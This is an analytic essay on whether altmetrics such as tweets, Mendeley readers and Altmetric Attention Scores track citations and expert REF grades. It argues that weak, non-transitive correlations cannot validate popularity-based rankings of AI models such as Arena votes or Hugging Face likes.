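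In *A multi-dimensional analysis of usage counts, Mendeley readership, and citations*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2024) followed 2016 engineering papers for five years. For the 16,799 journal papers, downloads and page views peaked in the first year, new readers peaked in the second, and citations levelled off from the third. Usage, readers and citations correlated with one another at 0.68 or more. Reader counts from the first two years predicted five-year citations better than early usage did.

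They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third. Part of the link between early usage and later citations passed through Mendeley readers, as expected if people download a paper, save it and then cite it. But the method assumes this causal order without proving it, and a fashionable topic could also raise all three counts.

Attention counts come from a more mixed group of people. Twitter users include many scientists, 477,000 of whom Yang and colleagues identified and found tended to share highly cited work, but they also include people who will never write a paper. Of the 11 indicators that Thelwall and colleagues tested, research highlights in Nature's journals, which professionals select, had the highest correlation with citations, at 0.373. How closely an indicator follows citations seems to depend less on whether it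 comes from the web than on whether the people behind it resemble the people who cite.

### Whether readers are evidence of quality

Under this explanation, a researcher saves a paper because she plans to cite it, so the save and the later citation reflect the same decision. Reader counts and citation counts would then correlate strongly even if researchers chose what to cite by fashion or by the author's reputation. Reader counts would still be useful for predicting citations, but they would have all the faults of citations and add little independent evidence that the papers are good.

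However, Thelwall and Fairclough think it likely that many or most saves never lead to a citation. In the median field, articles had 61% more readers than citations. Some people save papers for teaching or professional work, and Bornmann notes that others may want colleagues to think they have read a paper. A better test would count only readers who never cite the paper. If their numbers still followed citations, two separate groups would have come to similar judgments. Mendeley records whether a user is a student or a professor, so researchers could approximate this test by counting only students.

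Reader counts might also become less useful if careers depended on them. Anyone can open extra Mendeley accounts and save their own papers, whereas raising a citation count requires someone to publish something. Thelwall therefore advises against using reader counts in evaluations where people have a reason to manipulate them in advance.

Voting for an AI model's answer is not a step towards giving that model a benchmark score, whereas reading a paper can be a step towards citing it. Agreement between votes and benchmarks therefore cannot come from counting one decision twice. In this respect, a correlation of 0.6 between votes and benchmark scores would be better evidence than the same correlation between readers and citations. This is an inference from how the measures work, and common causes could still inflate the correlation.

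### Why a composite can do worse than its parts

The Attention Score combines many sources, so one might expect it to follow citations better than any single source. Whether it does depends on the weights. Suppose two indicators, in standard units, correlate with citations at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at ρ. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the composite's Pearson correlation with citations is

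(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ)

In an invented example, tweets correlate with citations at 0.3, news stories correlate with citations at 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. A composite that weights them equally correlates with citations at 0.28, slightly below tweets alone. If news counts three times as much as tweets, the correlation falls to 0.19. If tweets count three times as much as news, it rises to 0.32, above either part. A composite therefore improves on its best part only if the weights suit the criterion, which here is citations.

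Altmetric's older default weights count a news story eight times as much as a tweet. That is reasonable for measuring publicity, but it gives a lot of influence to a source that follows citations poorly. *A correlation comparison between Altmetric Attention Scores and citations*, a study of six PLOS journals, criticizes the weights for having no theoretical or empirical validation. In the data of Costas and colleagues, the unweighted sum of mentions followed citations slightly better than tweets alone. Tweets made up 83% of that sum, and the other mentions added a little information.

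The gap between 0.36 for Twitter and 0.18 for the Attention Score in the 2024 meta-analysis does not test this cleanly, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. The score followed citations much more closely in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. A 2021 meta-analysis of 35 health sciences samples found 0.19, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.25.

In that analysis, the correlation was highest in samples of all the articles from a field and year, lower among the most cited articles, and lowest among those with the highest Attention Scores. This is an example of restriction of range, the fall in a correlation when the objects compared differ little from one another. If the same holds for AI models, votes and benchmark scores should agree less among the few leading models than across the whole list.

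### Counts that depend on a platform

Most of the Twitter correlations predate changes to the service's name, owner and users. The papers in the 2024 meta-analysis date mainly from 2009 to 2016. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), researchers had been able to collect a million tweets a month for free, but in 2023 Twitter, by then called X, began charging $5,000 for the same amount.

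Some scientists then moved to Bluesky, a similar network. *Are there stars in Bluesky?* (2024) found that mentions of *Science* papers there quadrupled in November 2024. Bluesky still had less than 12% of the combined mentions on X and Bluesky for large general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, but it had 67% for *JASIST*, a journal of information science. A follow-up, *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025), found that by March 2025 the two networks were much closer to even for the general journal *PNAS*. A count from X alone would now understate some research communities' interest in new papers because they have moved elsewhere. Citations to the papers from those months are still accumulating, so it is too early to assume that the old Twitter figures hold for Bluesky.

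Reader counts also depend on a single company's product, but they cover more papers. Bornmann and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of papers have at least one Mendeley reader, with the lowest coverage in mathematics and computer science. Mendeley users are younger than researchers in general and tend to save papers from their own countries.

### Whether a low correlation is a merit

Many altmetrics researchers do not regard a weak correlation with citations as a failure. Bornmann points out that a high correlation shows an altmetric is not random but also makes it less of an alternative to citations. A low correlation could mean that the altmetric captures other kinds of impact. Erdt and colleagues go further, concluding that their weak correlations confirm this and that altmetrics complement citations.

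In some cases, tweets show attention that citation counts do not. A study in *PLOS Medicine* alleged that submissions to the Scottish Government had misrepresented research in favour of the alcohol industry. Three months after publication it had no citations, but members of the European Parliament, international organisations and a manager at the World Bank had tweeted it.

But a useless measure would also have a low correlation with citations. Squaring the Twitter correlation of 0.167 gives about 0.03, so tweets and citations share roughly 3% of the variation in papers' ranks. The other 97% may include influence on policy, but it also includes jokes, self-promotion and automated posts. Thelwall and colleagues note that in February 2013 the PLOS article with the most online attention was a study of parasite eggs whose title began "An In-Depth Analysis of a Piece of Shit". *Mapping the interaction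 between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) warns that heavy tweeting about a paper may reflect serious misreadings of its findings.

The reasoning is also flawed if a high correlation is taken to show that an indicator is valid and a low one that it adds information, because no result could then count against the indicator. To claim that tweets measure influence on society, one needs to show that they agree with another measure of that influence. The evidence so far is discouraging. Bornmann and colleagues describe a comparison of altmetrics with reviewers' assessments of societal impact, which suggested that altmetrics capture a form of "unknown attention" rather than the effects the reviewers were looking for.

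Defenders of preference rankings can likewise argue that users notice qualities a benchmark leaves out, such as clarity or tact. To support this, they would need to measure these qualities separately and show that the votes follow that measure.

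## Whether citations are a sound criterion for papers

A correlation with citations helps to validate an altmetric only if citations reflect research quality, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that authors also cite papers to criticise them, or as routine background. Academics usually define research quality by rigour, originality and significance, and citations mainly reflect significance. For example, a careful replication of a known result may be very rigorous but attract few citations.

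The direct check is whether papers that experts grade highly also have many citations. The UK produces such grades on a large scale every few years in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade the work that universities submit.

### Expert grades in the REF

*Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) uses provisional grades from the 2021 REF for 148,977 journal articles. Researchers can rarely get such data because the REF deletes the grades of individual articles. Two subject experts, usually senior researchers, agreed on each grade, from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading). The panel in each of 34 fields then calibrated the grades against one another.

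Thelwall and colleagues removed duplicates, recent articles and articles they could not match to the databases. This left 67,736 articles from 2014–2017 for testing citations and Mendeley readers, and 67,030 from 2014–2018 for testing tweets, news and the other counts that Altmetric collects. They calculated Spearman correlations with the grades separately for each field and year, so that older articles' extra time to collect citations would not distort the results, and reported the median across years.

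Citations correlated more strongly with the experts' grades than reader counts did in all but two fields, but usually not by much. Three of the correlations for reader counts were above 0.5. Correlations for tweets averaged 0.18 and exceeded 0.3 in eight fields. Those for news stories also exceeded 0.3 in eight fields but were generally weaker than those for tweets. Correlations exceeded 0.3 in five fields for blogs and in three for Facebook posts.

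So the first premise holds to some extent, depending on the field. Citations and readers were most informative in medicine, health and the physical sciences, moderately informative in mathematics, engineering and the social sciences, and nearly useless in the arts and humanities. Even a correlation of 0.5 means that the two rankings share only a quarter of their variation. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that none of the altmetrics "measure" quality, although a high count is weak or moderate evidence of it.

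Academics choose their best work for the REF, so the sample has few 1* articles, and this restricted range probably lowers every correlation. But the British use social media heavily, so altmetrics would probably have weaker correlations in most other countries.

The grades may also not be fully independent of citations. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, notes that the REF gives citation indicators a minor role in economics and in some health and physical sciences fields. Health and the physical sciences are also where citations agree best with the grades. If some assessors looked at a paper's citations before grading it, part of the agreement comes from citations influencing the grades. This is an inference, and the effect may be small, but the highest correlations probably overstate slightly how well citations match independent expert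 judgment.

Scientometricians often divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so that papers in fields with many citations gain no advantage. Thelwall and colleagues also found that in more than two thirds of the REF fields, these adjusted counts followed the grades less closely than raw counts did. This is probably because the database assigns papers to narrow fields by journal, and a paper's journal is often a poor guide to its topic.

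### Why the official analysis in 2015 found less

Mendeley reader counts had correlated much more weakly with REF grades in an earlier test. In 2015 the Higher Education Funding Council for England compared altmetrics with grades from the previous REF, using 19,580 articles from 2008. The correlation for reader counts was 0.19 overall, with a high of 0.44 in clinical medicine, and for tweets it was 0.07. Thelwall and colleagues calculated that the correlations for reader counts were on average about half as strong as those for citations.

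Most of the difference probably comes from missing data. The counts came from Altmetric, which was founded in 2011, three years after the articles appeared, so it would have missed many early tweets. It also collected Mendeley reader counts only for articles it had already found in other sources, such as tweets or blogs. An article that many researchers had saved but nobody had tweeted could have no recorded readers. For the 2021 grades, Thelwall and colleagues took reader counts directly from Mendeley.

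The official analysis had tested an incomplete copy of the reader counts, so the 2015 figures were a poor guide to what reader counts could show. A low correlation can come from a fault in the data collection or a fault in the proxy, and we can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

*Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the newer study, also tested the Altmetric Attention Score. The score indicated the grades almost as well as Mendeley reader counts did, and slightly better in 11 fields. This is surprising, because the score leaves out reader counts and correlates only weakly with citations in the pooled studies. Most of the 11 fields were in the arts, humanities and social sciences, where reader counts are a weak indicator and therefore easy to outperform. The comparison also excluded the 24% of articles that had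 no Altmetric record. Still, a test against citations alone would have underestimated how well the score indicates what experts value.

### Recommendations from biomedical experts

Bornmann and Haunschild (2018), in *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?*, used a different group of experts, the about 5,000 biomedical researchers on the recommendation service F1000Prime. These researchers recommended papers they had read and rated each as good (1 point), very good (2) or exceptional (3). A paper's score was the sum of its ratings. The sample was 33,683 recommended papers from 2011–2013.

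They first ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. A measure's loading on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension.

| Measure | Citation factor | Journal factor | Attention factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (four versions) | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Mendeley readers | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
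| Journal citation rates (two versions) | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Tweets | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Attention Score | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Reader counts mostly group with citations, while tweets and the Attention Score form a separate dimension. Reader counts also load fairly highly on the journal factor, so people seem to save papers partly because of where they were published.

Bornmann and Haunschild then tested how well each factor predicted the experts' ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in the citation factor was associated with a rating 0.75 points higher, compared with 0.19 points for the attention factor. The gap varied with the statistical method, narrowing to 0.13 against 0.09 in the version most favourable to tweets, but the citation factor was ahead in every version. In *Correction*, Bornmann and Haunschild (2025) changed only the average tweet counts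 they had reported, lowering the 2011 average, for example, from 10.7 to 4.1 per paper.

The F1000Prime score is a questionable measure of quality. Because it adds up the ratings, three experts who each call a paper good count for as much as one who calls it exceptional. The score therefore partly counts how many experts noticed the paper, so it may track citations more closely than a careful grade would. The sample also excludes papers that the experts did not select. The REF grades avoid the counting problem, since each article gets one grade however well known it is, and they also correlate more strongly with citations than with tweets.

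### Societal impact as a different construct

The REF also offers a way to test the claim that attention reflects a paper's effects on society, because universities submit case studies of how their research has benefited people outside academia, and panels grade these separately.

Bornmann and Haunschild describe a 2017 study in which Ravenscroft and colleagues compared the Attention Scores of papers cited in universities' case studies with the panels' impact grades. The correlation was −0.08, which Bornmann and Haunschild take as a sign that the scores and grades measure different things.

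That reading is probably too strong for this one result. Only about half of the papers had an Attention Score, and Ravenscroft and colleagues used Pearson's coefficient, which a few papers with very high scores can dominate. The test was also indirect, since the panels graded the case studies and not the papers. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that attention reflects societal impact.

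So the same Attention Score correlates weakly with citations, is nearly as good as reader counts at indicating expert grades, and has shown no relation to impact grades. Part of this variation comes from differences between the samples, but part is to be expected because a proxy's quality depends on what it is meant to measure. By inference, the validity of votes for AI models will also depend on whether one reads them as a measure of satisfaction or of capability.

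### Trials of whether tweets cause citations

Tweets and citations could also correlate because researchers find papers on Twitter and then cite them. Correlations cannot show whether this happens, but researchers can find out by experiment. They tweet about a random selection from a set of papers and later compare citations to the tweeted and untweeted papers. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be of similar quality on average.

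The largest reported effect comes from Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* They randomly assigned 112 articles on heart and chest surgery either to be promoted on Twitter or to a control group. One surgeon tweeted each promoted article and 11 others were to retweet it, to a combined 53,000 followers. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the control group.

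Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, tried to reproduce the result of Luc and colleagues' tweeting trial in *tweeting study yields no benefit* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020). They did not share their data, so he rebuilt the set of articles from a published list of titles. He found that it included 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the trial's stated rules excluded both. At a median of 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the controls 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

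Luc and two co-authors replied that Davis had measured citations at a different time. Davis (2020) answered in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* that citations accumulate and do not disappear. His argument is more convincing, because a lead of 2.4 citations could shrink to 0.6 only if the untweeted articles gained about 1.8 more citations each than the tweeted ones after the first year, and nobody has suggested why they would. Without the original data, the reported effect is not good evidence.

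A trial of 694 articles in cardiology journals reported 12% more citations for tweeted articles, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 15%. Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, reanalysed the data and found that the interval was far too narrow. The trial had used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but citation counts vary much more. With a model that allows for the extra variation, the estimate was almost the same, at 13%, but the interval ran from −5% to 33%. The journals had also made the promoted articles free to read for 24 hours, which could have attracted some citations by itself.

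*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial designed to resemble the way scientists normally tweet. Eleven life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 followers, each took one journal. For each tweet, the coordinator randomly picked five recent papers from that journal. The scientist tweeted one, and the other four served as controls. Each scientist did this ten times, which gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

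The tweets attracted attention. In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted papers had about twice as many tweets as the controls, but 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, and neither citation difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 770 tweeted papers to detect a difference of that size in Web of Science and about 330 in Google Scholar.

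*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) followed 177 neurosurgery articles for 4.5 years after the journal had tweeted half of them once. The tweeted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, a difference that was again not statistically significant.

Branch and colleagues also describe trials in public health and headache research. The table gives the estimated effect on citations for six trials, using Davis's figures for the two that he reanalysed.

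| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13%, not significant |
| Heart and chest surgery (Luc and colleagues) | 112 | Tweet and retweets by a network of surgeons | +12%, not significant |
| Cardiology | 694 | Journal tweets and a day of free access | +13%, not significant |
| Headache research | 48 | Press releases, graphics and several platforms | +11% to +19%, significant in two of three databases |
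| Life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | 550 | One tweet by a well-known scientist | +7% to +12%, not significant |
| Neurosurgery (Schmidt and colleagues) | 177 | One tweet by the journal | −22%, not significant |

Five of the six estimates lie between +7% and +19%, so a small positive effect is quite plausible, and most of the trials were too small to detect one. A large effect from ordinary tweeting looks unlikely.

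Studies that are not purely randomised tend to find larger effects of social media on citations. *Examining the Effectiveness of Social Media for the Dissemination of Research Evidence*, a meta-analysis, reports a moderate effect of 0.76 standard deviations, but only two of the eight studies behind that figure were randomised. In the others, the promoted papers may have been better to begin with.

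Önder and co-authors (2023) studied economics papers whose authors had also written about them for VoxEU, a site for research summaries. They used the timing of those columns to isolate differences in Twitter activity unrelated to a paper's merits. They estimate that having at least one tweet raises citations by 16% to 25%, and that doubling Twitter engagement raises them by 6% to 16%. The second range fits well with Branch and colleagues' trial, in which papers with twice as many tweets had 7% to 12% more citations.

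### What the trials mean for attention as a proxy

If an effect of about this size is real, some of the correlation between tweets and citations arises because publicity raises citations, which are the criterion. At the upper end of both of Önder's ranges, a first tweet adds 25% and going from one tweet to five adds about 41%, so a paper with five tweets would get roughly 1.8 times the citations of an untweeted one. In Costas and colleagues' sample of half a million papers, those with five or more mentions had about six times the citations of those with none. This is only a rough comparison across different fields, but most of that gap must have another source.

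Branch and colleagues think quality attracts both tweets and citations because "good papers are good", and Schmidt and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. The trials make it less likely that tweets cause citations, but they don't establish that quality explains both. An author's fame or a fashionable topic could still raise both counts, and randomly assigning tweets doesn't test for that.

The trials show most clearly that publicity can raise an article's Attention Score without bringing in more readers. In the neurosurgery trial, the two groups of articles should have been equally good on average, but the tweeted ones had an average score of 5.2 and the others 1.7. A single post by the journal had tripled the score, while visits to the articles' web pages were about the same in both groups. Among papers with few mentions, a difference in the score may therefore reflect only who ran a publicity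 campaign.

### When a language model predicts experts better than citations do

Citations have been the default criterion partly because nothing else was as cheap and agreed as well with experts. Thelwall argues in a 2025 paper on research evaluation that this is no longer true. A large language model such as ChatGPT can predict a paper's REF grade from its title, its abstract and the REF's definitions of each grade. In most fields, these predictions correlate more strongly with expert judgements than citation indicators do, and they are available on the day a paper appears.

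The evidence is less direct than the REF study of altmetrics. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) reports that earlier tests on published papers relied on the researchers' own grades or on proxies for expert grades, and that the correlations were positive in all fields but varied a lot between them. But the tests used older models, such as GPT-4o mini, so they may understate what current models can do.

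The models in these tests probably weren't judging the research itself. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores agree best with experts' when it is given only the title and abstract, and less well when it is given the full text. Assessing rigour would require the full text, so the model is probably guessing from the way authors describe their work. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that in several biomedical and technical fields ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with more complex wording. Citations had a weaker and usually negative relationship with complexity.

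If a language model's guess from the abstract can match experts' judgements better than years of citations, citations are a fairly weak guide to those judgements. That doesn't make the model's score a better criterion. Authors could write their abstracts to raise that score, and Thelwall warns that a researcher with 20 excellent papers according to one model might have only five according to the next. A citation at least records that someone mentioned the paper in new work, whereas a model's score has no such connection to the progress of research. Researchers validating an altmetric would do better to use expert grades where they can get them, and to treat a correlation with citations as an easy first check in the fields where citations and grades agree.

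## Why attention cannot vouch for a preference ranking at second hand

Attention correlates weakly with citations among papers. Even if citations measured research quality perfectly, and the most discussed AI models ranked near the top of Arena, it wouldn't follow that a high Arena rank is a sign of quality. When two variables each correlate with a third, the correlation between them usually remains undetermined. Here, the third variable also differs between the two cases, because attention to papers is not the same thing as attention to AI models.

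### Correlations that do not pass along a chain

Correlation isn't transitive. If A correlates with B and B correlates with C, A may still not correlate with C.

*Correlation and causation explained*, published in Significance, retells a baseball example that the statisticians Langford, Schwertman and Owens gave in 2001. Among the New York Yankees who batted at least 300 times in the 2000 season, players with more base hits tended to have more triples (a correlation of 0.526) and more home runs (0.293). Yet players with more triples had slightly fewer home runs (−0.096). A likely reason is that speed helps players hit triples and strength helps them hit home runs, while both count as hits. The sample is small, and removing one unusual player changes the last correlation to 0.067, which is still close to zero.

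This is easy to get wrong. Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, gave 279 introductory statistics students two positive correlations that shared a variable and asked what they could infer about the correlation between the other two variables. Forty-nine percent chose an answer in which it had to be positive, and only 13% got the question completely right.

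The simplest case comes from a reader's comment on *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (Giles, 2015), a post that links to Terence Tao's discussion of the problem. Two quantities that don't correlate with each other both correlate with their sum, at 0.71 if they vary equally.

Attention could easily be a sum of this kind. If a paper's tweet count depended equally on how useful its findings were and how famous its authors were, and these two things were unrelated, tweets would correlate at 0.71 with each. Anyone who inferred a link between fame and usefulness from those two correlations would wrongly conclude that famous authors tend to write more useful papers.

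### The limits on the third correlation

Two correlations do set some limits on the third. Call citations x, attention y and votes z, and for the moment pretend that somebody has measured all three on the same objects. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the limits by splitting x and z into a part that follows y and a remainder that doesn't. In standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

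x = r(xy)·y + √(1 − r(xy)²)·u

z = r(yz)·y + √(1 − r(yz)²)·v

Here u and v are the remainders, also in standard units, and neither correlates with y. To get the correlation between x and z, multiply the two expressions and take the average. The average of y² is 1, and the products of y with u and v average out to 0. This leaves

r(xz) = r(xy)r(yz) + r(uv)·√[(1 − r(xy)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

The unknown is r(uv), the correlation between the remainders. It depends on whatever citations and votes have in common apart from attention, and the two links contain no information about it. Since it can take any value from −1 to 1, the limits are

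r(xz) = r(xy)r(yz) ± √[(1 − r(xy)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

For two positive links, the lower limit is above zero only if the product is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling the common term gives a simple condition:

r(xy)² + r(yz)² > 1

If the two links are equally strong, each correlation must be above 0.707. Castro Sotos and colleagues point out that correlations this high are rare in many fields, and that even Cohen's "large" correlation of 0.5 is well below that. The same limits apply to Spearman's rho.

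*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) treats each variable as an arrow and a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, and 0.54 is about 57°. If y is 57° from x and 26° from z, the angle between x and z can be anything from 31° to 83°. A positive correlation between x and z is guaranteed only when the two angles add up to less than 90°. Very high correlations therefore carry over to some extent, because two arrows nearly parallel to a third must point in fairly similar directions.

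*Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) proves a rougher rule that is easier to apply. If the distance between two variables is 1 minus their absolute correlation, the distance between the ends of a chain is at most twice the sum of the distances along it. Two links with correlations of 0.9 have distances of 0.1 each, so the ends are at most 0.4 apart and their absolute correlation is at least 0.6. For links with correlations of 0.54 and 0.9, the limit is 1.12, which rules nothing out because no distance can exceed 1.

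### The argument with numbers

The pooled correlations between altmetrics and citations can serve as the first link. For the second, suppose that attention to AI models correlates with votes at 0.9, a very generous assumption. The last column gives the product of the two correlations.

| Measure for papers | Link to citations | Lowest possible result | Highest possible result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
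| Altmetric Attention Score | 0.18 | −0.27 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Twitter | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Mendeley readers | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

With either attention count, votes could be negatively correlated with whatever citations measure. With the reader count, the correlation must be positive, but it could be only 0.12. Even that minimum depends on the invented 0.9. If the second correlation is also 0.54, the possible range is −0.42 to 1.

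*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) calculates how strong the links must be to guarantee a given correlation. Under the limits above, if the second link is 0.9, the first must be at least about 0.83 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5 or more. None of the pooled altmetric correlations is close to 0.83.

So far we have treated citations as a perfect criterion. If they correlate with research quality at 0.5, roughly what expert grades suggest for the fields where citations work best, the chain has a third link. Adding up the angles for Twitter then gives a range of possible correlations from −0.90 to 1.

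The lower limits are worst cases, as a defender of the argument could fairly point out. The LessWrong post proves that if every direction for the arrows is equally likely, the expected value of the third correlation is the product of the two known links. Two positive links are therefore weak evidence of a positive third one, but the product shrinks quickly as links are added. For Twitter the expected value is 0.32 with the generous second link, and 0.16 once we add the link from citations to quality.

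The product is also a sensible estimate only when we know nothing else about the variables. In the discussion below the post, one commenter recommends asking what causes what. Two variables that each correlate with a middle one often correlate with each other if the middle one causes both, or if it passes an effect from one to the other. They need not correlate if the middle one is an effect of both, as with the sum of two unrelated quantities. Attention is largely an effect, because people react to findings, fame, jokes and press releases. But if quality drove citations, attention and votes alike, the third correlation could be well above the product. To know which case applies, we would already have to know whether votes reflect quality, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

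### Papers and AI models are different objects

This arithmetic works only if citations, attention and votes describe the same objects, but one link comes from papers and the other from AI models. A biomedical article has no Arena score, so the third correlation cannot be computed for any set of objects, and the limits in the table apply to a number that does not exist. I think this objection is more serious than the weakness of the links, because stronger links would not answer it. Even if tweets and citations had a correlation of 1 among papers, we still would not know how attention relates to quality among AI models.

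Combining links from different studies is sometimes reasonable. If one study correlates tweets with citations, another correlates tweets with downloads, and both use similar papers from the same years, the limits apply at least approximately. Safer and Watson have this kind of case in mind. But the studies have to sample the same population. Altmetric correlations change between the natural and social sciences and between citation databases, and AI models differ from papers much more than sociology papers differ from physics papers.

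Restricting the argument to AI models with a published paper would make the limits valid, since these models have citations, tweets and votes. But the limits would then be unnecessary, because an analyst could correlate votes with citations directly.

The only argument left is that attention probably reflects quality to some extent among AI models because it does among papers. This analogy could hold, but it needs evidence from AI models.

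### What likes and downloads measure

Most of that evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Users can download or like a model, and the site displays both counts. Companies such as Google and Anthropic don't publish their leading models for download, so many of the models at the top of Arena have neither count. The evidence therefore concerns open models, many of them small and built for one task.

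*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 2.67 million Hugging Face models in February 2026 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.36 between likes and downloads among the models it analysed. The likes were totals since each model's release, whereas the downloads covered the past 30 days and included automatic retrievals by software. The paper also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which cut the sample from 967,002 to 66,909, so the correlation does not describe the great majority of models. Even so, if two popularity counts from the same website agree this loosely, "attention to AI models" is not a single quantity that one could use as an intermediate step in validating a preference ranking.

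The most downloaded models illustrate the difference. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the top ten language models by downloads on 30 September 2025. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, came first with 11.6 million downloads. OPT-125m, an even smaller model from Facebook, came second with 8.1 million downloads but only 218 likes, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had fewer downloads and 4,689 likes. The rank correlation between downloads and likes across the ten models is 0.01, though this means little by itself because taking only the most downloaded models severely restricts the range. But nobody in 2025 thought GPT-2 was the best language model available. Its downloads more likely come from tutorials, automated tests and people who need a model that runs on cheap hardware. Six of the ten models have three billion parameters or fewer.

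Use in applications is another possible criterion. *The AI Community Building the Future* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) counted how many Spaces, the small web applications that people host on Hugging Face, used each model as of October 2023. This count correlated with likes at 0.66 but with downloads at only 0.29.

The analogy between papers and models gave the wrong prediction in the one case where we can check it. A download looks like the equivalent of saving a paper in Mendeley, since it is a step towards use, and a like looks more like a tweet, so the studies of papers would have led us to expect downloads to follow use better than likes did. The comparison is not entirely fair to downloads, because the counts covered only 30 days and Osborne and colleagues warn that the site may record them incorrectly. They also report using Pearson's coefficient for their activity measures, so a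 few extremely popular models may account for much of the 0.66.

### Popularity and performance

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested models' performance directly, rather than their use in applications. They took the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis (classifying texts as positive, negative or neutral) and ran them on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. They scored each model by F1, a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They also separated easy, ambiguous and hard examples, and tested the models both as published and after fine-tuning (further training on examples from the same data set). The table gives the range of rank correlations between popularity and F1.

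| Test | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Models as published | 0.09 to 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned, easy and ambiguous examples | −0.15 to −0.07 | −0.18 to −0.07 |
| Fine-tuned, hard examples | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

So popularity was a poor guide to performance, and for most examples the more popular models did slightly worse after fine-tuning. Kadasi and colleagues suggest that people choose models that are already visible, whatever their merits. Hugging Face encourages this to some extent by letting users sort search results by likes or downloads. Developers' claims are not much help either, since about 88% of developers overstated their model's performance in its documentation.

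The study probably makes popularity look somewhat worse than it is. The 100 most downloaded models accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads for this task, so the other 400 had very few each, and their order must be largely chance. This makes the download ranking less reliable and lowers every correlation in the table. Some of the mismatches also come from the criterion, which tested the models on English tweets. The model german-sentiment-bert ranked 12th by downloads but only 266th on easy tweets. The people who downloaded it presumably wanted to analyse German, and it may have been a very good choice for that.

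Wu and colleagues found that they could predict a model's popularity without measuring its performance. They trained a classifier to tell the most popular 10% of models from the least popular 80%, using 31 features such as the length of the documentation, the number of files and the size of the model. Given one model from each group, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Careful developers may write good documentation and also build good models, so this doesn't prove that popularity is independent of quality. But anyone who wanted to use likes as a measure of quality would have to rule out that they mainly reflect presentation.

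### A composite that skips the test

Researchers sometimes combine attention and citations into one index without checking that they measure the same thing. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, do this for benchmarks. They define the influence of a benchmark as

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

Stars are the equivalent of likes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because of the logarithms and the weight of 0.25 on stars, multiplying a benchmark's citations by ten raises its influence about as much as multiplying its stars by 10,000. Cebrian and colleagues divide each benchmark's influence among the institutions behind it and call an institution's total its "authority".

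The index ranks benchmarks and institutions, not AI models, but one could easily build a similar index for models from citations, likes and downloads. Using the formula means assuming that citations and stars are both signs of authority and that one is worth a quarter of the other. Testing these assumptions would require a separate measure of authority, such as a survey of which benchmarks developers rely on when choosing a model. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is arbitrary and that promotion can inflate stars.

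They did check whether the weight affects their results. With weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the same ten institutions ranked highest and the order of the top 20 did not change. This supports their conclusion that a few institutions dominate, but it does not validate stars. A weight of 0 removes stars from the index, so the check shows that stars hardly influence the ranking.

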